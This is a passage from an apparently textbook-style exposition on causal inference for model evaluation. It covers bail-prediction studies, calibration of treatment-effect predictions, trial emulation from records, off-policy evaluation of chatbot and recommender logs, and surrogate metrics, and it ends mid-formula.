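In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences in judges' leniency to get around part of this problem. They trained a model on released defendants in New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

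To test such a model, one can start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and let the model jail the riskiest of them until it has released as few people as the strict judges. Everyone it still releases has a recorded outcome. With the figures above, the result might be:

| Who decides | Released, per 100 defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 80 | 16 |
| Strict judges | 60 | 9 |
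| Lenient judges, then the model | 60 | 6 |

In the actual data, when strict judges jailed more people, they drew the additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency.

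Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of releasing people strictly by predicted risk. The policy could reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison with strict judges, because the policy would release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to assume how those people would behave, and they tried several assumptions.

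The comparison with strict judges can also overstate the model's skill, because the model starts with people whom lenient judges have already screened, and those judges may be better at assessing defendants. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that pooling the judges requires assuming that they all have the same private information and preferences. He reanalyzed New York's data one judge at a time without this assumption. For each judge, he looked for released defendants who failed to appear in court more often than some group of jailed defendants could have if released, given the outcomes under other judges. At least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, mostly about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk.

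Rambachan estimated that an algorithm would do at least as well as the judges if it replaced them only where they made these mistakes. Replacing them completely had ambiguous results. Under the least favorable assumptions about the jailed defendants, it could reduce welfare by up to 25%, depending on how harmful jailing people is considered relative to missed court dates.

Judges may also care about things other than risk, such as whether a defendant would lose a job if jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulated gains remained after adjustments for employment and marital status, but no dataset records everything a judge might value.

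### Advising judges instead of replacing them

Courts usually give judges risk scores as advice, and the bail simulation doesn't measure the effect of that advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history.

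Random assignment of the advice makes it possible to compare errors despite selective labels. Suppose that of every 100 defendants, judges without the advice release 75 without bail, of whom 20 offend and 55 don't. With the advice, they release 70, of whom 17 offend and 53 don't. Wrongful releases fall by 3. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would not offend if released, so judges who release 2 fewer of them must needlessly require bail from 2 more. Total errors therefore fall by 1 per 100, although the number of errors in each group is unknown.

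In the trial, showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it from 70% to about 76%, but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the score automatically would have caused more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended. An advantage over judges therefore can't be assumed for every score, though this result doesn't refute the bail study, which tested a more complex model in another city.

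Judges vary in how well they use advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Advice can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expected less blame for mistakes when the algorithm had recommended release.

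### Training labels or a test

The bail and dropout models both learned from ordinary records. Natural experiments were used only to test what happened, or would happen, when people acted on the predictions, but they can also provide training data. Near a cutoff, one can treat the label a student receives as nearly random and use the methods for randomized data to learn how its effect varies with students' features. When judges are randomly assigned, one can use the assignment as an instrument and train with the losses designed for instrumental variables.

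As with randomized trials, training needs much more data than testing. In Wisconsin, the estimated average effect had a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Splitting the same students into two equal groups would give a margin of about 14 points for the estimated difference between the groups' effects. A model trained on these students could learn almost nothing about who benefits most. The data are weak even for testing, since they can't distinguish a model that predicts no effect from one that predicts a gain of 10 points.

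### Away from the cutoff

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect only for students near the cutoff. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so if the label raised graduation by 4.8 points for everyone who got it, there would be about 340 more graduates per grade. But a student with a score of 0.3 may need far more help than a school can offer, or may benefit more than a student who was likely to graduate anyway, and results from students near the cutoff can't show which. Moving the cutoff to label twice as many students could also reduce the attention each one gets.

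Perdomo and colleagues proposed a simpler way to target help, using a model with only features of schools and districts. Of the 11% of students this model chose, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the 11% chosen by the full model. They argue that the simpler model is just as useful if help adds 5 points to the graduation rate in either group. This requires assuming that help has the same effect on both groups, including students away from the cutoff. In their data, estimates for subgroups such as low-income students fell within the same range as the overall estimate, but these too came from students near the cutoff. The student-aid reminders described earlier had quite different effects on students with different chances of applying. The simpler model could still be the better choice, because its group had higher attendance and test scores and might respond more to help, but it would miss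 struggling students in good schools.

Differences in judges' leniency likewise give effects for defendants on whom judges disagree. These effects help predict what would happen if strict judges acted more like lenient ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) considers such a policy for New York, in which the strictest 90% of judges would have to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Even under this policy, a strict judge might meet the quota by releasing different people than a lenient judge would, and their failure rate could be higher or lower. A policy of releasing nearly everyone would extend beyond this evidence to defendants whom no judge has released.

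## How can one check that a model predicts effects correctly?

A held-out patient's record shows whether a predicted outcome was right, but not whether a predicted effect was, because it never contains both potential outcomes. A model can also predict outcomes accurately and still get effects wrong. In the earlier example of a trial, 70% of treated and 55% of untreated patients recover. A model that predicts these two rates has a mean squared error of 0.229, while one that ignores the treatment and predicts 62.5% for everyone has an error of 0.234. The second model misses the whole effect, yet its error is less than 3% larger, and it could easily have the lower error if it also used the patients' ages.

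*Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) gives an example of a model whose predictions barely depended on the treatment. Xu and Yadlowsky trained two models on 320,000 users from Criteo's advertising experiment and tested them on 320,000 others. Ads raised the conversion rate by about 0.12 percentage points. A causal forest estimated the average effect at 0.11 points, but an S-learner built from a random forest estimated it at 0.0015 points.

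### Comparing the arms within groups

To test a model, one uses it to predict the effect for each participant in a randomized trial it was not trained on, then groups the participants by predicted effect. The predictions depend only on features recorded before treatment, so chance still determines who got treated within each group. The difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates in a group is therefore an unbiased estimate of the treatment's average effect in that group.

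Suppose the trial has 4,000 participants, and each group contains 500 treated and 500 untreated people:

| Group | Average predicted effect | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predictions | 2 points | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Second | 8 points | 63% | 54% | 9 points |
| Third | 14 points | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| Highest predictions | 24 points | 65% | 48% | 17 points |

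The model's average prediction of 12 points is close to the 11 points observed in the trial, but its predictions are spread twice as widely as the observed effects. A line fitted through the four pairs has a slope of 0.5 (standard error 0.19), so each additional point of predicted benefit corresponds to only half a point of actual benefit. This slope is called the calibration slope, and it is 1 for a well-calibrated model. Slopes below 1 are common because flexible models fit chance differences in the training data as if they were differences in effects. One remedy is to shrink the predictions toward their average, here by half, and test them again on new participants.

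If people had different chances of treatment, one averages the doubly robust labels within each group instead of comparing raw rates. The same test works on ordinary records if there are no unmeasured confounders. Otherwise, the same bias can enter both the model and the test, so the two may agree even though both are wrong.

### Subtracting the trial's noise

The squared gaps between predicted and observed effects in the table are 16, 1, 4 and 49, and their mean is 17.5. The square root of that mean, 4.2 points, overstates the model's typical error because each observed effect has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Even perfect predictions would miss the observed effects by about that much.

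Let p be the prediction for a group, τ the group's true average effect, and τ + ε the trial's estimate. The sampling error ε has mean zero and variance v. Then

E[(p − τ − ε)²] = (p − τ)² + v − 2E[(p − τ)ε]

If the prediction is independent of the trial's sampling error, the last term is zero, and the expected squared gap is too large by exactly v. In the table v is about 9.6, so the corrected mean squared error is 17.5 − 9.6 = 7.9, or a typical error of about 2.8 points. This figure is uncertain because there are only four groups. Even a perfect model would produce a mean squared gap of 17.5 or more about one time in eight.

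The subtraction is wrong if the prediction contains some of the trial's own noise. A model that had memorized the trial's results would match them exactly, and subtracting v would give it a negative squared error. A milder version of this problem can arise in Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, which predicts an advertising campaign's effect partly from purchases and other outcomes among users eligible to see the ads. Those outcomes also enter the experiment's estimate, so chance variation in them can raise both the prediction and the estimate. Gordon and his coauthors think this is unlikely to change their results much, but subtracting all of v in such a case would make a model look better than it is.

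Xu and Yadlowsky remove the noise without estimating v. For each participant, they subtract the predicted effect from that participant's own label and from the average label of everyone else in the group. They multiply the two differences and average the products. The participant's noise is independent of the others' noise, so it cancels on average, as it does when Netflix splits its test groups in half. In one simulation with a perfectly calibrated model and 500 people in 20 groups, the uncorrected method gave a mean squared error of 0.22, almost as large as the variance of the predictions (0.25), while the corrected method gave −0.01.

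On the Criteo data, the corrected error was about 0.2 percentage points for the S-learner and zero for the causal forest. But the causal forest's confidence interval included typical errors of up to 0.09 points, which is large compared with the average effect of 0.12 points. Xu and Yadlowsky therefore advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, because a small trial will often find no evidence against a bad model. They recommend choosing the largest error tolerable in practice and testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

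### Ranking people and choosing whom to treat

A model that predicted 11 points for every participant would be well calibrated in this trial and useless for deciding whom to treat. An uplift curve, or the closely related Qini curve, tests the ranking instead. It plots the total gain against the share of people treated, starting with those who have the largest predicted effects. For every 1,000 people, the observed effects in the table give:

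| Share treated | Additional recoveries, largest predictions first | Additional recoveries, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 55 |
| 75% | 95 | 82.5 |
| 100% | 110 | 110 |

The area between the two curves measures how well the model ranks people. Doubling every prediction would leave the curve unchanged, so a good curve doesn't show that the predictions are calibrated.

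Medical researchers also use matched pairs. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (Maas, Kent and colleagues, 2023) matches patients who received different treatments and uses the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed effect. An existing measure, the C-for-benefit, is the chance that, of two pairs, the one with the larger predicted benefit also has the larger observed benefit. A single pair is weak evidence, because its two patients may differ in ways unrelated to the treatment.

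*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines decision accuracy as a model's ability to tell which patients would benefit by more than some threshold. A trial can also estimate the value of following the model's recommendations. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only if it raises the recovery rate by more than 10 points. The model would recommend it for the two groups with average predictions of 14 and 24 points. The estimate uses only participants whose random assignment matched the recommendation, meaning treated people in those two groups and untreated people in the others. Their average recovery rate is (64 + 65 + 54 + 54)/4 = 59.25%.

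Treating everyone would give 63%, and treating no one would give 52%. After deducting 10 points for each person treated, following the model scores 54.25, compared with 53 for treating everyone and 52 for treating no one. The advantage over treating everyone is 1.25 points with a standard error of 1.1, so even 4,000 participants are too few to confirm that the model is worth using. The same calculation works on a deployed system's logs if the system chose its actions with known probabilities.

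### When records reproduce a trial's result

Many estimates of effects come from records, with no randomized data to test them on. To find out how far to trust such estimates, researchers have tried to reproduce the results of randomized trials from records.

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested statistical methods against a randomized experiment on National Supported Work, a US program that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The randomized comparison found that the program raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and estimated the effect again using the standard statistical methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. The men from the two surveys had earned an average of $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the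 experiment.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyzes a subset of these data with newer methods. The subset includes 185 trained men with recorded earnings for both 1974 and 1975, and the experimental estimate of the effect of training on their earnings is $1,794. A raw comparison with men from one of the surveys gives −$8,497. After adjustment for ten characteristics, every method gives a positive effect, and several estimates are close to $1,794.

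That success was at least partly luck. With the other survey, the same methods give estimates from $4 to $2,420. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the adjusted estimates are negative. Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates an "effect" on something the action could not have changed, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data correctly gave an effect near zero, but every method based on the surveys gave a large negative one. An analyst without a trial could have run this test on the survey data and learned that the estimates might be wrong.

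Even where the survey comparison got the average effect right, it got the conditional effects wrong. Estimates from the experiment ranged from −$236 to $3,817 for men with different characteristics, while those from the survey comparison ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. Restricting the comparison to similar men narrowed the second range to −$2,877 to $5,758 and brought the two sets of estimates into rough agreement. Some of the remaining spread is sampling noise, but a program that used these estimates to choose its participants would still often choose badly.

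Online advertisers have far more detailed records, but selection in their data is also more complicated, because algorithms show ads to people who are likely to buy. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) covers 15 experiments on Facebook. In half of them, the estimates from records differed from the experimental results by a factor of three.

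Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and over 5,000 features per user. Each experiment randomly divided users into a test group, who could see the campaign's ads, and a control group, who could not. To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw an ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for the features in two ways. One matched users with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also used predictions of the outcome, much as the doubly robust label does. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which ads increased each kind of outcome among people who saw them:

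| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison. Still, in three quarters of the 1,673 comparisons, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when few people would have bought without the ad, because there was less selection to correct. Even in these cases, the average error remained high.

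Both analyses covered the same users, outcomes and dates, so unmeasured confounding is the most likely explanation. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook used auctions to choose who saw each ad, and the auctions relied on details that it did not keep for later analysis.

### Drug trials and insurance claims

Records reproduced trial results considerably better in medicine. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports an attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied its eligibility rules, treatments and outcomes as closely as the claims allowed, and registered it before analyzing the results. They then used more than 100 characteristics to match patients who started different drugs.

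The correlation between the trials' results and the claims-based results was 0.82. Two thirds of the claims-based estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval, and three quarters agreed with the trial on statistical significance. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, so the drug reduced the rate of cardiovascular events by 13%. The claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after. Two trials were still running when the team made its estimates, so nobody could have tuned the analysis to match their results. For these two, the claims data gave hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later gave 0.98 and 1.28.

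Some of the estimates from claims were clearly wrong. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but the estimate from claims was 1.13, which made the better treatment look worse. After seeing the results, the team divided the trials by how closely the claims analysis had reproduced their design. The correlation was 0.93 for the closer half and 0.53 for the other half.

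Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked for the differences that mattered most in 29 of the trials. They found three:

- Treatment began in a hospital, where claims do not record which drugs patients receive.
- The trial made participants stop an existing medicine at the start, so its result partly reflected the effect of stopping.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking their medicine sooner.

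Before Heyard and colleagues accounted for these differences, the results disagreed 1.9 times as much as chance would produce. Afterward, the ratio was almost exactly 1. But they selected the three differences from ten candidates using only 29 trials, so the explanation may fit these trials better than it would fit others.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that emulations agree better with trials when they match the trial's design more closely. Across 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, the correlation between their results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. However, the review's best combination of design features explained only about a tenth of the variation in agreement. The correlations may also be too high, because some failed emulations may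 have gone unpublished. Researchers generally did the emulations after the trial results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration.

The success with drugs also came partly from the choice of questions. Wang and Schneeweiss picked trials whose main confounders were recorded in the claims, and they compared people starting one drug with people starting another, even when the original trial had used a placebo. People starting two different drugs resemble each other more than job trainees resemble the general public. The evidence supports using records when analysts know what determined the action, have measured it, and can study the same question the trial tested. It gives little support for trusting a model merely because it adjusts for thousands of features.

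### Second trials and new populations

A model of individual benefit can fail in a second trial even if nothing about the treatment or the patients has changed. Suppose true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the first trial estimates each group's effect with a standard error of 6 points. Then only 9/(9 + 36), or 20%, of the variance in the estimates comes from true differences between groups. A group that looks 10 points better than average in the first trial will, on average, be only about 2 points better in the second.

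When a model fails in a second trial, testing it on held-out participants from the first trial helps identify the cause. If it fails there too, as in the two large trials mentioned earlier, noise is enough to explain both failures. If it succeeds there, the population or the treatment probably differs between the trials.

Reweighting an average effect for a new mix of people, as for the referral hospital in the first example, works only if the conditional effects are the same in both places, though recovery rates may differ. The original trial must also have included people like those in the new population, and both the action and its alternative must be the same. For example, a job-training course will have a smaller effect in a city where people who don't enroll can take a similar course elsewhere.

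Analysts also have to decide which measure of the effect is likely to stay constant. A drug might, for example, halve every risk or reduce every risk by the same number of percentage points. A model that assumes the wrong one will mispredict the effect wherever the risk is higher or lower than in the trial.

Differences between populations may explain some of the failed emulations. In two studies in the review by Wang and colleagues, 98.8% of the patients in the records were men, compared with 66% in the trials, and the results from the records differed significantly from those of the trials. Other differences could have contributed, and across all 106 pairs, agreement was only weakly related to similarity in age and sex. In advertising, the model that Gordon and colleagues trained on past experiments was less accurate for advertisers, industries and years absent from its training data.

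Randomly splitting one trial's participants can't reveal this kind of failure, because both halves come from the same places. Holding out entire hospitals, or the most recent year, is a better test, but it covers only places and changes like those already in the data. For a very different population, a small local trial provides more direct evidence. With 1,000 participants and recovery rates like those in the table, it would estimate the average effect to within about 6 percentage points. This precision is enough to detect a large failure, but not to test the model's predictions for separate groups.

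### Randomizing the advice itself

Even a model that predicts effects well may not improve decisions, because people can ignore its advice or follow it in the wrong cases. Comparing past cases where people's decisions happened to match the model's advice with cases where they didn't is not enough to show whether the model helps. *From Average to Individual*, an article in a critical-care newsletter, describes the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis. Patients did better when their doctors' decisions happened to match its recommendations, but the doctors may have departed from those recommendations mainly in the hardest cases. Critics concluded that the evaluation could not support the claims made for the system and warned that using the system could seriously harm patients.

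A more direct test is to show people the advice in a randomly chosen set of cases and compare the outcomes of all cases with and without it, including those in which people ignored it. The Dane County trial of bail recommendations, which Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed, used this design. It tests the advice as it is used, including how it is worded and how judges react to it. If the same people handle cases with and without advice, they may learn its patterns and apply them to the cases without it, which makes the advice look less influential than it is. Randomizing whole courts or clinics avoids this problem but requires many of them.

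Kosuke Imai and colleagues, who also studied the Dane County experiment, classify defendants by how they would behave under each decision. Good advice should make judges stricter with people who would offend only if released, and more lenient with people who would not offend either way. Nobody can observe which kind a defendant is, so estimating the advice's effect on each kind requires a further assumption, such as that the case file records everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. Randomizing the advice does not guarantee this. Random assignment alone is enough to compare the total number of errors judges make with and without advice, as in the earlier example.

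These trials need to be large because advice changes only some decisions. Suppose it changes 6% of them, roughly the rise in agreement seen in Dane County, and each change lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of bad outcomes then falls by 0.9 points. If about 20% of cases have bad outcomes, a trial as large as Dane County's has a standard error of 1.8 points and would probably miss the improvement. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 60,000 cases.

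One could reduce this number by asking judges for a provisional decision and randomizing the advice only when it disagrees with that decision. If the two disagree in 30% of cases, the same improvement amounts to 3 points among those cases, and about 5,600 disagreements would be enough, which would require roughly 19,000 cases in total. However, judges who have already committed to a decision may be less willing to change it.

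## How can a deployed system collect randomized feedback?

A trial of advice to judges might need tens of thousands of cases, which could take a court years to hear. A search engine or chatbot makes that many choices very quickly and records how people respond to each one. But these records don't show what effects the alternatives would have had unless the system made its choices partly at random.

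Suppose a chatbot can answer in style A or style B, and users approve or disapprove of each answer. The chatbot always uses A for easy prompts and B for hard ones, because its developers believe those styles suit them. Users approve of 80% of its answers to easy prompts and 40% of its answers to hard ones. The logs contain no style B answers to easy prompts, so they would look the same whether users would have approved of 90% of such answers or 10%.

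The remedy is to choose at random some of the time and record the probability of each choice. The rule that made the recorded choices, together with its probabilities, is the logging policy. Suppose the chatbot now uses style A for 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, and style B for the rest. For 1,000 prompts, half of them easy, the logs might contain:

| Prompt and style | Answers | Approved | Probability of this style | Approvals ÷ probability |
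|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, A | 450 | 360 (80%) | 0.9 | 400 |
| Easy, B | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.1 | 450 |
| Hard, A | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.1 | 150 |
| Hard, B | 450 | 180 (40%) | 0.9 | 200 |

Style B does better than style A on both kinds of prompt, but in the raw logs users approve of only 45% of B's answers and 75% of A's, because B mostly handled the hard prompts. Inverse-probability weighting, the method used earlier for the hospital records, corrects for this. The weighted approvals add up to 550 for A and 650 for B, so using A for all 1,000 prompts would give an approval rate of 55%, and using B would give 65%. The calculation uses only the choices, the approvals and the recorded probabilities, so it would work even if nobody had noted which prompts were hard.

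### Testing a new policy on old logs

The same logs can be used to estimate how well a policy would do that nobody has ever deployed, which is called off-policy evaluation. Let pᵢ be the recorded probability of the choice made for prompt i, yᵢ the outcome, and πᵢ the probability that the new policy would have made the same choice. The estimated value of the new policy is

(1/n) Σ (πᵢ/pᵢ) × yᵢ

For a policy that uses B on easy prompts and A on hard ones, π is 1 for the 100 answers that match it and 0 for the other 900. The estimate is (450 + 150)/1,000 = 60%.

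Estimates like this are noisy when they depend on choices that the logging policy rarely made. In the example, the 65% estimate for style B has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, mostly because each approval of B on an easy prompt counts as ten. If a fair coin had picked every style, the standard error would be 3.0 points. With accurate predictions, the doubly robust label would reduce the standard error from 6.6 points to about 2.5.

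Another common solution is clipping, which caps the weights. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) explains that a lower cap reduces noise but increases bias. In the example, a cap of 5 would cut the standard error for B to 3.4 points, but it would also change the estimates to 47.5% for A and 42.5% for B, putting the worse style ahead. There is no standard cap. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which studies advertising systems that never logged their probabilities, uses a cap of 100 in its synthetic tests and 20 in its production test. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plain average with a formula that is less sensitive to extreme values.

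Developers can also train a new policy on the logs by searching for the one with the highest estimated value. The search makes the noise problem worse, because when a program compares thousands of policies, the highest estimate may be due to chance. Estimates are also noisiest for the policies that differ most from the logging policy. Counterfactual risk minimization therefore subtracts a penalty for the estimate's variance. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), this penalty keeps the new policy similar to the logging policy. As a result, training may miss a much better policy that the logs barely cover.

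### News articles and search results

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested off-policy evaluation against live results on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed one group of visitors featured articles picked at random from about 20 candidates, which produced about 40 million records. To evaluate an algorithm, the researchers went through these records in order. They kept a record, and let the algorithm learn from it, only when the algorithm would have picked the article the visitor saw. Since every article had the same chance of appearing, the kept records are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have encountered in live use.

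Over the same ten days, another group of visitors saw the articles that Yahoo's own system rated highest. The click rates estimated from the random records closely matched the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day overall, once the researchers counted a visitor's repeated views of an article as one. They needed this correction because live visitors often saw the same article several times and became less likely to click on it.

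This method is simple, but with 20 articles it discards 19 of every 20 records. For a fixed policy, the error grows with the square root of the number of options.

Search engines have a different problem, called position bias. People click more on results near the top partly because they don't look at the others. Suppose everyone looks at the first result but only 20% look at the fifth. If the fifth result is relevant to 50% of users and the first to 30%, the fifth will get clicks from 10% of users and the first from 30%. Dividing each click rate by the chance that people looked at the result gives 50% for the fifth and 30% for the first, which puts them in the right order.

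Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this weighting to train a ranking model for a search engine for scientific articles. They ran a small experiment to estimate how likely people were to look at each position. For a week, the engine swapped the top result with the result at a random position among the first 21, and they compared how often people clicked on the same result in both places. People were only about 12% as likely to look at the lowest positions as at the top, so a click in the lowest positions counted about eight times as much. The training clicks came from 21 days of ordinary use without randomization.

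The researchers then mixed results from two rankings on the same page and counted which ranking got more clicks for each query. The weighted model beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against the same kind of model trained without weights, it won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The method assumes that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its position. In tests with artificial clicks, overestimating small chances of looking did little harm, but underestimating them could do more. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) also found that correcting for position improved a ranking model for eBay, though only on offline measures.

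### Public data with random exposure

Academic researchers can rarely run such experiments, so they rely on the few datasets that companies have released. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, compare several of them:

| Dataset | Randomly chosen items shown | Different items | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4,640 | 300 | Ratings |
| Yahoo R3 | 54,000 | 1,000 | Ratings |
| Yahoo R6A | 45.8 million | 271 | Clicks |
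| Open Bandit | 2.7 million | 80 | Clicks |
| KuaiRand | 1.2 million | 7,583 | 12 kinds, including viewing time |

The KuaiRand data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that replaced some recommended videos with random ones for two weeks in 2022. The data are unusually detailed, but they overrepresent heavy users because they include only the 27,285 people, out of over 200,000 in the experiment, who had seen at least ten random videos. Kuaishou withheld the replacement rate for commercial reasons.

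Companies often don't record the probability of choosing each item, even for their own use. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) explains that calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation when there are many items, and that systems often draw an item at random without computing its probability.

### Randomness that chatbots already have

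Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Athey, Imbens and Ji propose using this variation to run small experiments. Suppose a company wants to know whether users prefer responses that contain more facts. Comparing users who got factual responses with users who didn't would be misleading, because factual responses mostly go to people with homework questions, who may be more engaged to begin with. The company could instead generate two responses to each prompt, show one at random, and save the other. It would then look only at pairs in which one response was factual and the other wasn't. Within those pairs, users who saw the factual response would have, on average, the same mix of questions as those who didn't, even if nobody recorded the questions.

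If the two responses weren't equally likely, the comparison has to weight them to account for their relative probabilities, which some models' programming interfaces can supply. If the interface doesn't supply them, the company can rerun the model until the feature that the user saw, such as factual content, has appeared a set number of times. If it takes 20 runs to get five factual responses, the weight is 20/5 = 4. Athey and colleagues prove that these weights are right on average, while weights based on a fixed number of runs are too large on average. The reruns must use the same model, prompt and settings as the original response.

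This method estimates the effect of factual responses as the model writes them. If those responses also tend to be longer or less friendly, the estimate includes the effects of length and tone. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to favor such responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

Confounding also arises when users choose their model. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and then rate it highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with replay (running every model on stored prompts), is enough to correct this. The experiment measures how users rate different responses, and replay provides the responses each model would give. Ordinary logs are then needed only to reduce noise. The proof covers single responses, but not long conversations,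 where the user's replies shape what the model writes next.

They tested this on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, with artificially confounded logs. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one for each article, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. With only 20 randomized ratings and no logs, the average shortfall was 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that also used 2,000 log entries. With 200 randomized ratings and no logs, the shortfall was slightly lower, at 0.0121. These differences are small, and some are noise. In another set of runs, 200 randomized ratings without logs gave a shortfall of 0.0140. Using only the confounded logs also gave 0.0128, so the confounding in this test apparently had little effect.

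### When can a click stand in for a later benefit?

Randomization gives the effect on whatever the system measures. A click arrives within seconds, but a company may want to know whether people will still use its service in six months. A surrogate is a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters. To predict an action's later effect from its effect on a surrogate, one normally needs three conditions:

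- The action affects the later outcome only through the surrogate.
- The estimated relationship between the surrogate and the later outcome is causal, and not the result of some unmeasured factor that affects both.
- That relationship is the same for the new action as in the data used to estimate it.

A misleading headline violates the first condition because it raises clicks but lowers trust, which clicks don't measure. Free time can violate the second, as in the earlier Netflix example.

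*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, though they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Most of the exceptions involve content quality, pricing, or aggressive attempts to raise revenue. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, they were more active after a month by most measures, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

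Long-running past experiments can test a surrogate directly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 1,098 test groups at Netflix to compare effects predicted from the first 14 days with effects measured over 63 days. The results matched (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time, but a rule that never found any effect would have been right 79% of the time, because about 79% of the groups showed no significant effect over 63 days. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days. The results for launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that the early prediction would have launched, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days. The prediction caught 65% of the changes that had such a benefit, and it never recommended one that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues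 argue that the missed improvements are acceptable because shorter tests let a company try up to four times as many ideas.

The best surrogate depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a surrogate's quality as the correlation, across experiments, between its *measured* effect and the true long-term effect:

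quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

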